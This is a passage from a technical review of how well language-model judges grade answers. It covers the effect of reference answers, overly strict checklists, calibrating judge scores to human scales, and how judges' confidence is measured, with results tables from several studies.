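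As the solver model predicts, weak judges gained most. Compared with detailed instructions and no reference, RefEval raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama-3.1-70B's only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B's fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. Shi and colleagues highlight a gain of 17.4 points for Llama-3-8B, but 12.2 of those points came from better instructions, without any reference. On MT-Bench, another set of instructions without references averaged 76.5%, almost the same as RefEval's 76.7%.

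Stronger judges need better references. When Shi and colleagues gave leading models human-edited references, all the models improved on a set of deliberately misleading pairs.

RefEval also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, which is roughly what better accuracy alone would produce. If judges made their mistakes independently, moving from 73.7% to 79.1% accuracy would raise their agreement by about 6 points. The rise in agreement therefore adds little to the evidence from accuracy.

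References also helped when models were trained on their own judgments. Shi and colleagues had two small models judge their own answers, with or without references from DeepSeek-V3, and trained each model on its own verdicts. The references raised the Llama model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 67.5 to 73.1, and the Qwen model's from 65.1 to 70.0. Both models improved substantially on coding and maths, but the Qwen model gained less on creative tasks.

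### References the judge writes for itself

If no reference exists, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. By the reasoning above, this adds no knowledge, and in the table it improved on the basic instructions by only one point.

A reference answer does change how the judge works. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and then grade weaker models' answers to the same questions. Answering a question correctly correlated only weakly with judging it correctly, after allowing for whether the graded answer was right. The judges were also too lenient, passing a share of answers 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Evidently, many of them either don't behave like the solver in the model or abandon their own answer once they read a plausible one.

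When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own answer as the reference, the correlation rose by 0.35 on average. This makes a judge's test scores a better guide to its grading, but any errors in the judge's answers carry over into its verdicts. A judge that answers 60% of questions correctly, and strictly fails whatever differs from its own answer, will fail 40% of correct answers. If it makes the same mistakes each time, running it several times won't reveal the problem.

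A judge may do something similar without writing an answer down. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to find errors in short factual answers. It flagged 54% of the correct answers when the prompt included the question, compared with 20% when it didn't. They suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer internally and mark different answers wrong. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is tentative.

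A model-written reference may be more useful as a source for a rubric. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a small model scored 0.38 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, when the rubrics came from a model-written reference, and 0.34 when they came from the question alone. Turning an answer into criteria might remove some incidental details, though the experiment doesn't test that.

### When the judge doesn't believe the reference

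A reference is no use if the judge overrules it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones and telling judges to grade by the reference they were given. For a question whose original answer is the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the swapped reference might be Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. Each question then gives four cases:

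| Reference shown | Answer to grade | Right verdict under the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |

Lehmann is a plausible swap, in the study's terms. In a random swap, the new reference is an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, so a question about goalkeepers might get the name of someone who never played football. The study tested 13 general-purpose models on four sets of questions, and people checked the swaps and the labels. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions.

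| Judge, on SciQ | Random swap: original reference | Random swap: swapped reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Plausible swap: swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

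The largest losses came from rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference, but a judge that rejected every answer would still score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored as low as 36.2%, so it must also have passed the original answer at least 27.6% of the time when the reference contradicted it.

The judges understood the task, because the drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference was the wrong answer the judge itself believed. They also followed references more readily on fast-changing facts, where they presumably had weaker beliefs. Judges will probably follow a reference about a shop's return policy too, since few models will have firm beliefs about it.

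Changing the prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction cut GPT-4o's loss on random SciQ swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss on random swaps to 66.2 points but reduced the loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8.

The random swaps make the problem look larger than it usually is, because real mistakes in references tend to be plausible, and even a person might reject an absurd reference. The problem also isn't common to all models, since GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set. But developers usually train judges from much smaller models, and none of the 13 judges had been trained specifically for judging. Lee and colleagues propose training on cases where the reference contradicts what the judge has already learned, but they didn't try it.

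Following references more closely also has a drawback, because a judge that always follows them will repeat every mistake in them. That's acceptable when a user has checked the references, but less so when another model wrote them.

### When many answers are acceptable

Even a correct reference can mislead. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in 310 news summaries, with and without the article and a correct human-written summary.

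| What the judge saw besides the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

When given the article, the judge stopped flagging most of the correct sentences. Adding the reference summary alongside the article undid most of that improvement. The paper's explanation is that two good summaries often select different facts, so the judge treated a true sentence as unsupported if the reference left it out. The judge may have relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long article. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same results, but they used the same judge and summaries.

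The second test used questions with one right answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer. The paper concludes from the two tests that references help when only one answer is acceptable but hurt when many are.

Some of the gain on these questions is exaggerated, because a correct answer largely repeats the reference and the judge can easily recognise it. A fairer comparison is the share of wrong answers the judge caught, which was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage. The baseline was also weak if it was the same one that improved by 0.145 when the judge no longer saw the question, which would put the score without help at about 0.79.

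The results support the first half of the rule better than the second. In Shi and colleagues' tests, RefEval raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5% on a summarisation dataset, where many answers are acceptable. Their judges chose between two summaries, so penalising whatever the reference omits would count against both and partly cancel out. In Kumar and colleagues' test, every such penalty was a false alarm. Whether the judge treats a difference from the reference as a fault may therefore matter more than how many answers are acceptable.

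Some differences between an answer and the reference are easy for a judge to handle. One question in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) asks how many albums a band would have made if it had released two more than the two it did. The reference is a full sentence, and one of the answers is just "4". BLEU, a measure of shared wording, gives that answer 0, but the paper's judge gave it 10 out of 10.

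Differences in content are harder. Suppose the kettle shop's policy lets customers choose between a refund and a free replacement, and the reference mentions only the refund. A reply says, "We can send you a free replacement, or you can return the kettle within 30 days of delivery for a full refund." A judge that checks each claim might find:

| Claim in the reply | In the reference? | In the shop's policy? |
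|---|---|---|
| The shop can send a free replacement | No | Yes |
| The customer has 30 days from delivery to return it | Yes | Yes |
| The shop will give a full refund | Yes | Yes |

The reply scores 3 out of 3 when judged by the policy but 2 out of 3 when judged by the reference, and it loses to a reply that copies the reference, although it offers the customer more. RefEval's instruction to discourage extra content could have the same effect. The shop could show the judge the policy, or add a criterion that requires the deadline and refund terms to match the reference but allows any other remedy the policy permits.

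In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "solution fixation" for penalising valid answers that differ from the reference. But they found that on ordinary examples, references raised the accuracy of all six judges they tested, by 0.57 to 4.74 points. Average accuracy can rise even if a judge becomes less accurate on unusual but correct answers.

Testing whether a judge simply rewards resemblance to the reference requires good answers that differ from it. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, gives its judges a reference solution, although a good essay may be worded quite differently. To check the judges, it also has them grade the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and a restatement of the facts. These controls should reveal a judge that can't tell a good answer from an irrelevant one. But the only good answer among them is the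 reference, so a judge that simply rewarded resemblance would pass.

### Training with and without references

A trained judge also has to work when there is no reference. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same pairs of answers twice, once with a reference and once without. They then trained 7-billion-parameter judges on 3,500 examples with references, without references, or with a random mix of the two, which they call reference drop. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-4's verdicts, which the researchers had checked and corrected.

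| Training examples | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| Without references | 75.87% | 73.09% |
| With references | 75.69% | 80.15% |
| A mix of both | 76.86% | 80.35% |

Zhu and colleagues' results show clear harm from a mismatch in only one direction, although they describe both as harmful. The judge trained with references did about as well without them as the judge that had never seen any. Giving a reference to the judge trained without them lowered its agreement by 2.8 points and made it more biased towards whichever answer came first. Mixed training avoids this harm and was slightly better than either specialised judge, so there is little reason not to use it.

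References helped larger judges less. In the full version, with mixed training on 100,000 examples, a reference added 3.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter judge, 1.1 for the 13-billion one and 0.3 for the 33-billion one. This resembles the pattern in RefEval, although here the target is GPT-4's verdict. Giving GPT-4 the reference changed its verdict in most cases, so a judge with a reference may agree with GPT-4 more partly because both were given the same text.

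Later researchers have adopted the idea more than they have tested it. The judge in *Self-Judge* (2024) processes each batch of training data twice, once with the reference and once without, and learns to give the same scores without it as with it, so that it can grade either way. Pombal and colleagues supplied references for only half of their new instructions so that their judge could do the same. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024) confirms that a judge trained without references does worse than one trained with them, and finds that translating the references makes no significant difference, but it doesn't test training on a mixture of examples with and without references.

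Mixed training teaches a judge to grade without a reference, which is a different skill from following a reference it would otherwise judge wrong or recognizing a good answer that differs from the reference. To learn to recognize such answers, a judge needs training examples that give full marks to answers unlike the reference. The Feedback Collection has some, since each instruction comes with a second response that scores 5, in addition to the reference. But GPT-4 wrote both, so they may be more alike than answers written by two people.

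All of those references also carry a score of 5. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the score attached to a reference substantially shifts the distribution of a judge's scores. So if someone gives PROMETHEUS a merely decent reference answer labelled a 5, its scores may be too high.

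## Do the judge's scores match the human scale?

Most of the evidence so far concerns agreement, but a judge can agree closely with people while scoring everything a point too high. Fewer researchers have measured score calibration (the level and spread of a judge's scores), and they have mostly studied prompted judges. A trained judge learns its scale from its training labels, which for PROMETHEUS were GPT-4's target scores rather than human scores.

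Essays are a useful test because trained raters grade them on established scales. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the scores of a panel of AI judges with human scores for essays from ENEM, a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below. On another set of essays, pairs of trained human raters differed in average strictness by at most 1% of the score range, but the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

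The judges also used too little of the scale. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some compression would appear even with a perfect judge, because essays with very high human scores have often been scored generously by chance. The paper checked for this effect and still found strong compression, though it describes the analysis as exploratory. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which judges avoided extreme scores, and *MAGIC* (2025) found the same when a model graded essays trait by trait.

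A judge's offset can also depend on the criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge scored essays about 0.6 levels below the human label on cohesion and 1.6 levels below on grammar. Across five judge set-ups, scores matched the label exactly for 36% to 45% of essays on cohesion, but for 0.4% to 19% on grammar. Shifting each trait's scores by its own constant brought agreement to between 1.1 points below the paper's reference level and 5.6 points above it. So most of the error on these essays was a constant offset for each trait, but a single correction for all six traits would not have removed it.

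### The checks determine how strict the judge is

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether switching to another model helps when a judge seems too strict. They built 12 artificial cloud-computing accounts with known security problems, and wrote 24 correct reports on them and 48 flawed ones. A flawed report might miss a problem, invent one or exaggerate a problem's impact. The judge answered a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report passed only if every answer was yes.

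The researchers wrote six checks per account by hand, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. The table gives the share of correct reports that passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge in the first three columns, and the last column covers three Claude models.

| Checks | Yes-or-no checklist | Same checks as one paragraph | Each check scored 1 to 5 | Checklist, range over three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
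| Hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 95.8% to 100% |
| Model-written | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0% to 4.2% |

With Sonnet as the judge, both sets of checks caught every flawed report. Changing the content of the checks moved the pass rate for correct reports by about 90 points, while changing the judge or the format moved it by a few. Nearly all the wrongful failures came from checks for things the task never required, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. In the kettle example, this would be like checking that the reply offers a discount on the next order, which would make a careful judge fail every reply that followed the shop's policy.

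Even reasonable checks add up when an answer has to pass them all. If check $k$ passes a correct answer with probability $p_k$, and the checks make their mistakes independently, then

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) = \prod_k p_k$$

If a correct answer had to pass ten checks, and each independently failed 5% of correct answers by mistake, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct answers would pass. The rule for combining checks therefore matters too. With another model-written draft, allowing one "no" raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%.

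One weakness of this experiment is that the same researchers defined a correct report and wrote the successful checks. They also tested the judge on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked unsupported claims in model answers. Without a checklist, the judge passed 80.6% of the answers that people considered faithful. With ten generic model-written checks it passed 41.2%, while the share of unfaithful answers it caught rose only from 88.1% to 95.0%. Several checks forbade drawing conclusions from the sources or combining passages, though the annotators had accepted both. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph, it passed 75.0% of the faithful answers, so the format mattered here too. On SummEdits, a set of human-labelled summaries, the ten-check list lowered the pass rate for good summaries less, from 91.1% to 76.7%.

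The choice of judge may matter more than the table suggests, because all three judges came from one company. The ENEM panel, which mixed models from different companies, disagreed widely about the same essays. Vague scales probably explain part of this disagreement. When Asgari and colleagues replaced the checks with a generic scale from 1 to 5 and passed only reports that got a 5, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A judge has less to decide when applying a concrete check than when choosing between a 4 and a 5. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found a similar pattern in exam marking. The choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores when the judges had a rubric, but scores were higher and differed more between judges when they had none.

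### Correcting the checks

Asgari and colleagues then tried to repair the model-written draft that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. Asking a model to review and reword it three times didn't change that figure. Having the model write its own test reports didn't help either, because it wrote the "good" reports to the same mistaken standard, so its intended verdicts matched the judge's on at least 71 of 72 tests. Showing the model 36 reports labelled pass or fail, along with the judge's answers to each check, raised the share of correct reports passed to between 80.6% and 83.3%, and the judge caught no fewer bad reports. On RAGTruth, 48 human labels raised the share of faithful answers passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of unfaithful answers caught fell by less than two percentage points.

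Further review without labels can undo this. One round lowered the RAGTruth figure from 71.4% to 46.4%. After four rounds of review by Opus, the share of correct reports that passed the hand-written checks fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mostly because Opus added requirements that reports give advice on fixing the problems.

To find out which checks were responsible, the researchers divided each failure equally among the checks that had caused it. If $F_i$ is the set of checks that answer $i$ failed, each check in the set gets

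$$\phi = \frac{1}{|F_i|}$$

This equals the check's Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among contributors. Suppose a bad reply about a kettle fails two checks, one on the deadline and one on the refund. Each check gets half a point of credit. The shop could delete either one and still catch the reply, but if only the deadline check had failed it, deleting that check would let the reply through. When checks fail a correct answer, the points count as blame instead. Of 186 checks that models deleted during review, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only 2 had ever failed a correct one.

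Restricting the reviewing model to deleting or merging checks avoided the damage on the security reports, but there was still a loss of about 8 points on good summaries. The best safeguard froze every check that came from a person or from labels, and used labelled examples to screen all other changes. It kept nine of ten review sequences close to their starting quality.

Accuracy, a common measure for testing judges, can make a checklist this strict look good when most of the test reports are flawed. The draft checklist that passed 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be about 52% on a balanced test set, but about 89% (0.1 × 5.6% + 0.9 × 98.6%) on one where 90% of the reports are flawed.

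### Judges can be too generous with the same criteria

A judge can have good checks and still apply them less strictly than people would. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with 457 criteria. People passed 47.1% of cases, while the judges passed 55.6% to 62.9%. A judge with the 62.9% pass rate can't reach a kappa above about 0.69 with the human labels, even if the extra passes are its only errors.

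The paper's remedy is to drop criteria on which judges disagree. It estimates how measurable a criterion is as

$$\hat q = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of answers graded and $n_{\text{agree}}$ is the number on which all the judges gave the same verdict. If they agree on 8 of 10 answers, $\hat q$ is 9/12 = 0.75, and the criterion fails the strictest threshold of 0.80. At that threshold, kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743. This takes no human labels, but it needs at least three judges and doesn't fully remove the leniency. If all the judges are too generous about a criterion in the same way, they agree with one another and the criterion stays.

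### LLM-Rubric: fitting nine answers to each rater

Developers need some human scores to correct a shared leniency. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) leave the judge unchanged and train a small network to predict human scores from the judge's answers. They wrote nine questions for rating conversations with a technical-support chatbot. Four are about sources: whether they could answer the user's questions, how many claims have a citation, whether the citations support the claims, and whether better sources were available. The others cover naturalness, redundancy, conciseness, the number of turns, and the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 4.

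GPT-3.5 answers each question in a separate call. The system records the probability of every possible answer, so a judge torn between 2 and 3 provides more information than a bare "3". All these probabilities form a list $x$. For a human rater $a$, the network computes

$$z_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1;x]\big), \qquad z_2 = \sigma\big((W_2 + W_2^a)[1;z_1]\big)$$

$$\hat p_a(y_i \mid T, Q_i) = \text{softmax}\big((V_i + V_i^a)[1;z_2]\big)$$

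Here $T$ is the conversation, $Q_i$ is question $i$ and $y_i$ is the rater's answer. The notation $[1;x]$ means $x$ with a 1 in front, which provides a constant term. The function $\sigma$ lets the network learn relations that aren't straight lines, and softmax turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. All raters share the weights $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V_i$, while those marked $a$ belong to one rater. The predicted score is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

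$$\hat y_i^a = \sum_{y} y\,\hat p_a(y \mid T, Q_i)$$

Suppose the network predicts two raters' satisfaction scores for the same conversation, on a scale from 1 to 4. It gives the four scores probabilities of 5%, 15%, 40% and 40% for a generous rater, and 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% for a strict one. The predictions are the probability-weighted averages, 3.15 for the generous rater and 2.3 for the strict one.

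Three people from a pool of 24 rated each of the 250 artificial conversations used for training, which gave 741 usable questionnaires, about 31 per rater. Hashemi and colleagues first trained the network to predict the answers to all nine questions, then trained it further on satisfaction alone. They tested it on 223 real conversations that 13 of the same raters held with the chatbot and then rated. They measured how far its predictions were from the human satisfaction scores using RMSE, the square root of the average squared error.

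| Prediction of satisfaction | RMSE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's most likely answer | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Average of the judge's answer probabilities | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Average human score in training, for every conversation | 0.82 | none |
| Network using only the judge's answer on satisfaction | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Network using all nine answers | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The judge's own satisfaction scores predicted human scores less accurately than guessing the same score for every conversation. Fitting the judge's scores to human ones cut the error from 0.901 to 0.784, and adding the other eight questions cut it to 0.422. By these figures, about three quarters of the improvement came from the extra questions.

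The extra questions gave the network more answers from the judge and more human answers to learn from. One ablation separated these effects by giving the network all nine of the judge's answers but training it only on human satisfaction scores, which resulted in an error of 0.525. So most of the benefit came from the judge's answers, and training on the human answers to the other eight questions reduced the error by another 0.10.

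However, an error of 0.422 doesn't fit with a correlation of 0.350. If the human scores have standard deviation $s$, predictions with correlation $r$ must satisfy

$$\text{RMSE} \ge s\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The human satisfaction scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a correlation of 0.350 implies an error of at least 0.75. Hashemi and colleagues say the network explains about three quarters of the variance in the human scores, but that correlation allows only about 12%. The figures for the simpler methods don't conflict. Perhaps the researchers computed the two measures over different groupings of the data. The correlation also rose when they added the questions, so the questions probably helped, but the size of the drop in error is doubtful.

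The fitted network also depends on the raters and questions it was fitted to. Removing the rater-specific weights raised the error to 0.601, the largest increase from any single change. The network has no such weights for a new rater, and it has no $V_i$ for a new question until people have answered that question for some conversations.

### RULERS: a fixed checklist, quotations and fitting

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RULERS*, also use a general model without training it, but control more of how it grades. Their method has three stages:

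1. A model turns the rubric into a fixed list of traits and checks. The judge gets exactly the same list for every text.
2. The judge scores each check 0, 1 or 2 and supports its scores with word-for-word quotations. A program confirms that each quotation appears in the text.
3. The system fits the resulting scores to human ones.

In the second stage, a program computes the score for trait $k$ on a scale from 1 to $S$ as

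$$s_k = \text{round}\big(1 + (S-1)\mu_k\big)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average of the checks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On a six-point scale, checks of 2, 2, 1 and 1 give $\mu_k = 0.75$ and a score of 4.75, which rounds to 5. If the judge supplies too few genuine quotations, the program caps the score below a set threshold.

The third stage has two steps. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, combines the trait scores into one number $z$. Quantile matching then puts that number on the human scale:

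$$g(z) = F_{\text{human}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{model}}(z)\big)$$

$F(z)$ is the share of scores at or below $z$. If the model scores an essay higher than 90% of the others, the essay gets the score that 90% of human-graded essays fall at or below. This corrects the level and spread of the scores without changing their order. A matching distribution is weak evidence of good grading, because the method would give random scores the human distribution too.

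Hong and colleagues therefore report quadratic weighted kappa, which compares scores text by text and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The table covers two sets of essays (ASAP 2.0 and DREsS), one of summaries (SummHF) and one of short texts written from data (WebNLG). The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and they used 200 human-scored examples for the fitting.

| Method | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
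|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score, fitted | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
| CheckEval (an ordinary checklist), fitted | 0.546 | 0.389 | 0.328 | 0.582 |
| RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |
| RULERS without the fixed checklist | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| RULERS without quotations | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| RULERS without quantile matching | 0.657 | 0.340 | 0.491 | 0.504 |

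Fitting alone helps, but on essays it falls well short of the full method, RULERS. On DREsS, fitting one overall score raised kappa from 0.240 to 0.345, compared with 0.529 for RULERS. On WebNLG, fitting raised kappa from 0.492 to 0.561, which was more than half of the gain from the full method, which reached 0.614. On SummHF, RULERS had no clear advantage over the fitted checklist.

Removing quantile matching hurt most on all four sets, although on SummHF removing the fixed checklist hurt almost as much. The version without quantile matching still used ridge regression, which also learns from human scores, so the table doesn't show how RULERS would do without human labels. Many of the differences between the last three rows and full RULERS are close to the margin of error.

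The three drops on ASAP 2.0 add up to 0.11, while RULERS is 0.17 ahead of one fitted overall score. Part of the remaining lead may arise because the regression in RULERS can weight several traits separately, whereas Hong and colleagues fitted only the final score for the simpler methods. LLM-Rubric gained from extra questions in a similar way. Fitting the individual CheckEval answers would test this explanation and show more clearly how much the fixed list and the quotations add.

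The researchers also tested whether rewording a rubric changes the results. One version reversed the order of the rubric, and another paraphrased it, so that "crystal clear and completely logical" became "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". RULERS' agreement with people stayed relatively stable across all versions, while methods that read the raw rubric each time tended to shift more. The difference was smaller on WebNLG, whose rubric is short and simple. A method that scores traits separately and then adjusts the results to human scores was also somewhat steadier, so this adjustment probably accounts for some of the stability.

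It is useful to know that a judge's scores stay stable when the rubric is reworded, but a judge that ignored the rubric would also give perfectly stable scores. The test would be more informative if it were paired with one that swaps in a different rubric.

### What fitting costs for each rubric

Correcting a judge's average score takes relatively little data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a simple linear correction with a flexible one that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. Both kept the average within 0.08 points of the human average on a five-point scale, regardless of how many pairs of human and judge scores they used. With 100 pairs, the linear correction matched the human distribution better, and the two methods had about the same error on individual answers. With 1,500 pairs, the flexible method was better on every measure.

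| Approach | Human labels | What the labels change |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the checks (Asgari and colleagues) | 36 to 48 pass-or-fail labels | The content of the checks |
| Linear correction (*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*) | About 100 scores | Level, and a uniform stretch of the scale |
| Flexible correction (same paper) | About 1,500 scores | The whole distribution |
| RULERS (Hong and colleagues) | 50 to 200 scores | Weights of the traits, level and spread |
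| LLM-Rubric (Hashemi and colleagues) | 741 questionnaires of up to nine answers | Weights of the questions, and each rater's use of the scale |

Some of these methods still work with less data. LLM-Rubric performed reasonably well with a fifth of its questionnaires, about six per rater, and had nearly stopped improving with 80% of them. Going from 100 to 200 examples raised RULERS' kappa by only 0.005 on ASAP 2.0, but by 0.06 on SummHF. With 100 examples on SummHF, RULERS had done worse than one fitted overall score. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), corrections fitted to a small number of human labels consistently beat the judges' raw output, including on accuracy.

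More labels can't make up for an unclear task. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared corrections across models, methods and amounts of data, and found that their success depended most on the dataset. It suggests that clearer task definitions and separate corrections for different attributes are the most promising ways to improve. But separate corrections require many human scores when a judge is meant to accept any rubric. At 100 human scores per rubric, a team with 20 rubrics would need 2,000, plus 100 for each new one.

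## Does the judge's confidence match how often it is right?

Correcting a judge's scores removes errors that affect most answers in the same way, but it doesn't show which verdicts are likely to be wrong. A user who can check only a few verdicts needs the judge's confidence to choose which ones. The three usual measures of confidence are token probabilities, a number the judge states, and agreement across repeated runs, and each has its own weaknesses.

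### Measuring a judge's confidence

For a yes-or-no judge, one can divide the probability of yes by the combined probability of yes and no, as in the earlier formula for single criteria. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) first adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean yes, and does the same for no, so that different spellings of the same answer count together.

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other words, the confidence in a yes is (0.50 + 0.10) / (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.15) = 0.8. This method takes a single run, but it needs access to the probabilities, and at least one provider gives only those of the 20 most likely tokens.

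The formula ignores the 0.25, which can cause trouble if the judge was about to write something like "Let me compare the two replies" instead of a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for two other models. On 924 such pairs, they took the verdict from the first token anyway. It changed on 89.7% of the pairs when they swapped the order of the two answers, so the first token mostly favoured whichever answer came first. When they let the judge finish writing, 47.5% of the verdicts changed. Accuracy hardly moved in most conditions, so a user who checked only accuracy could miss the problem.

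Asking the judge for a number is simpler and works with any model, though the judge doesn't always give one. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, one judge gave no readable number in 21% of cases.

Running the judge ten times and counting the verdicts takes ten times the compute of a single run and measures confidence only in steps of 10%. It also can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

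### When the judge reasons first

Most of the trained judges described earlier write feedback or reasoning before the verdict. This changes what the verdict's token probability means. If $x$ is the case, $z$ the reasoning and $v$ the verdict, then

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, z)$$

The left-hand side is the confidence a user wants. The token probability from a single run is only $P(v \mid x, z)$, the probability of the verdict given the reasoning the judge has just written.

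Suppose a judge is unsure whether the kettle reply is polite enough. When it reasons before giving a verdict, it concludes that the reply passes in 60% of runs and that it fails in 40%. In each run, it then gives the verdict matching its conclusion a probability of 99.9%. The 60:40 split is visible only over repeated runs, because the judge looks almost certain in each one.

Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report this near certainty in *VERDI*, where judges' token probabilities rise above 0.999 when the output has a fixed JSON structure. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concluded that token probabilities couldn't show whether "conflicting" had been a serious candidate for the judge's verdict, because the written reasoning had already settled the verdict and the final answer merely copied it.

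Reasoning isn't the only cause, though. *Cherry-pick Override* also told the judge to answer with a single letter, and the letters for the other three verdicts each had a probability below one in ten billion.

Some judges even tend to assign higher token probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their correct ones. Qi and colleagues found this for three sizes of Qwen3.5. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help find errors, and the token probabilities of the three models scored between 0.32 and 0.49.

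VERDI instead estimates confidence from the judge's reasoning. It checks whether the individual steps support the verdict, how clearly the claims favour one side, and how well the judge grounds them in evidence. A small statistical model then combines these signals into a probability, with no extra runs of the judge. VERDI raised AUROC to between 0.56 and 0.70 on Qwen3.5 and reached 0.72 to 0.91 on GPT-4.1-mini. It scored 0.73 to 0.88 on the factual rubrics in a company's own eight-rubric system. VERDI can therefore rank verdicts by how doubtful they are, but the verdicts it rates at 80% may not be right 80% of the time.

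### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues provide the main baseline for judges without a rubric or a reference answer. They tested 14 general-purpose models on the 350 pairs of answers in JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table shows eight of these models, with accuracy from the runs in which the judge stated its confidence.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
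|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 0.13 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.35 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Less accurate judges had higher ECE, mainly because their confidence didn't fall along with their accuracy. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4o's average confidence over ten runs was about 97%, although it was right only half the time. That would mean it nearly always gave the same verdict each time it judged the same item, even when the verdict was wrong.

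This may be why ten runs usually did worse than stated confidence, despite using more compute. Stated confidence had a lower ECE for 9 of the 14 judges. The exceptions included all three DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length and so have more opportunity to reach different verdicts.

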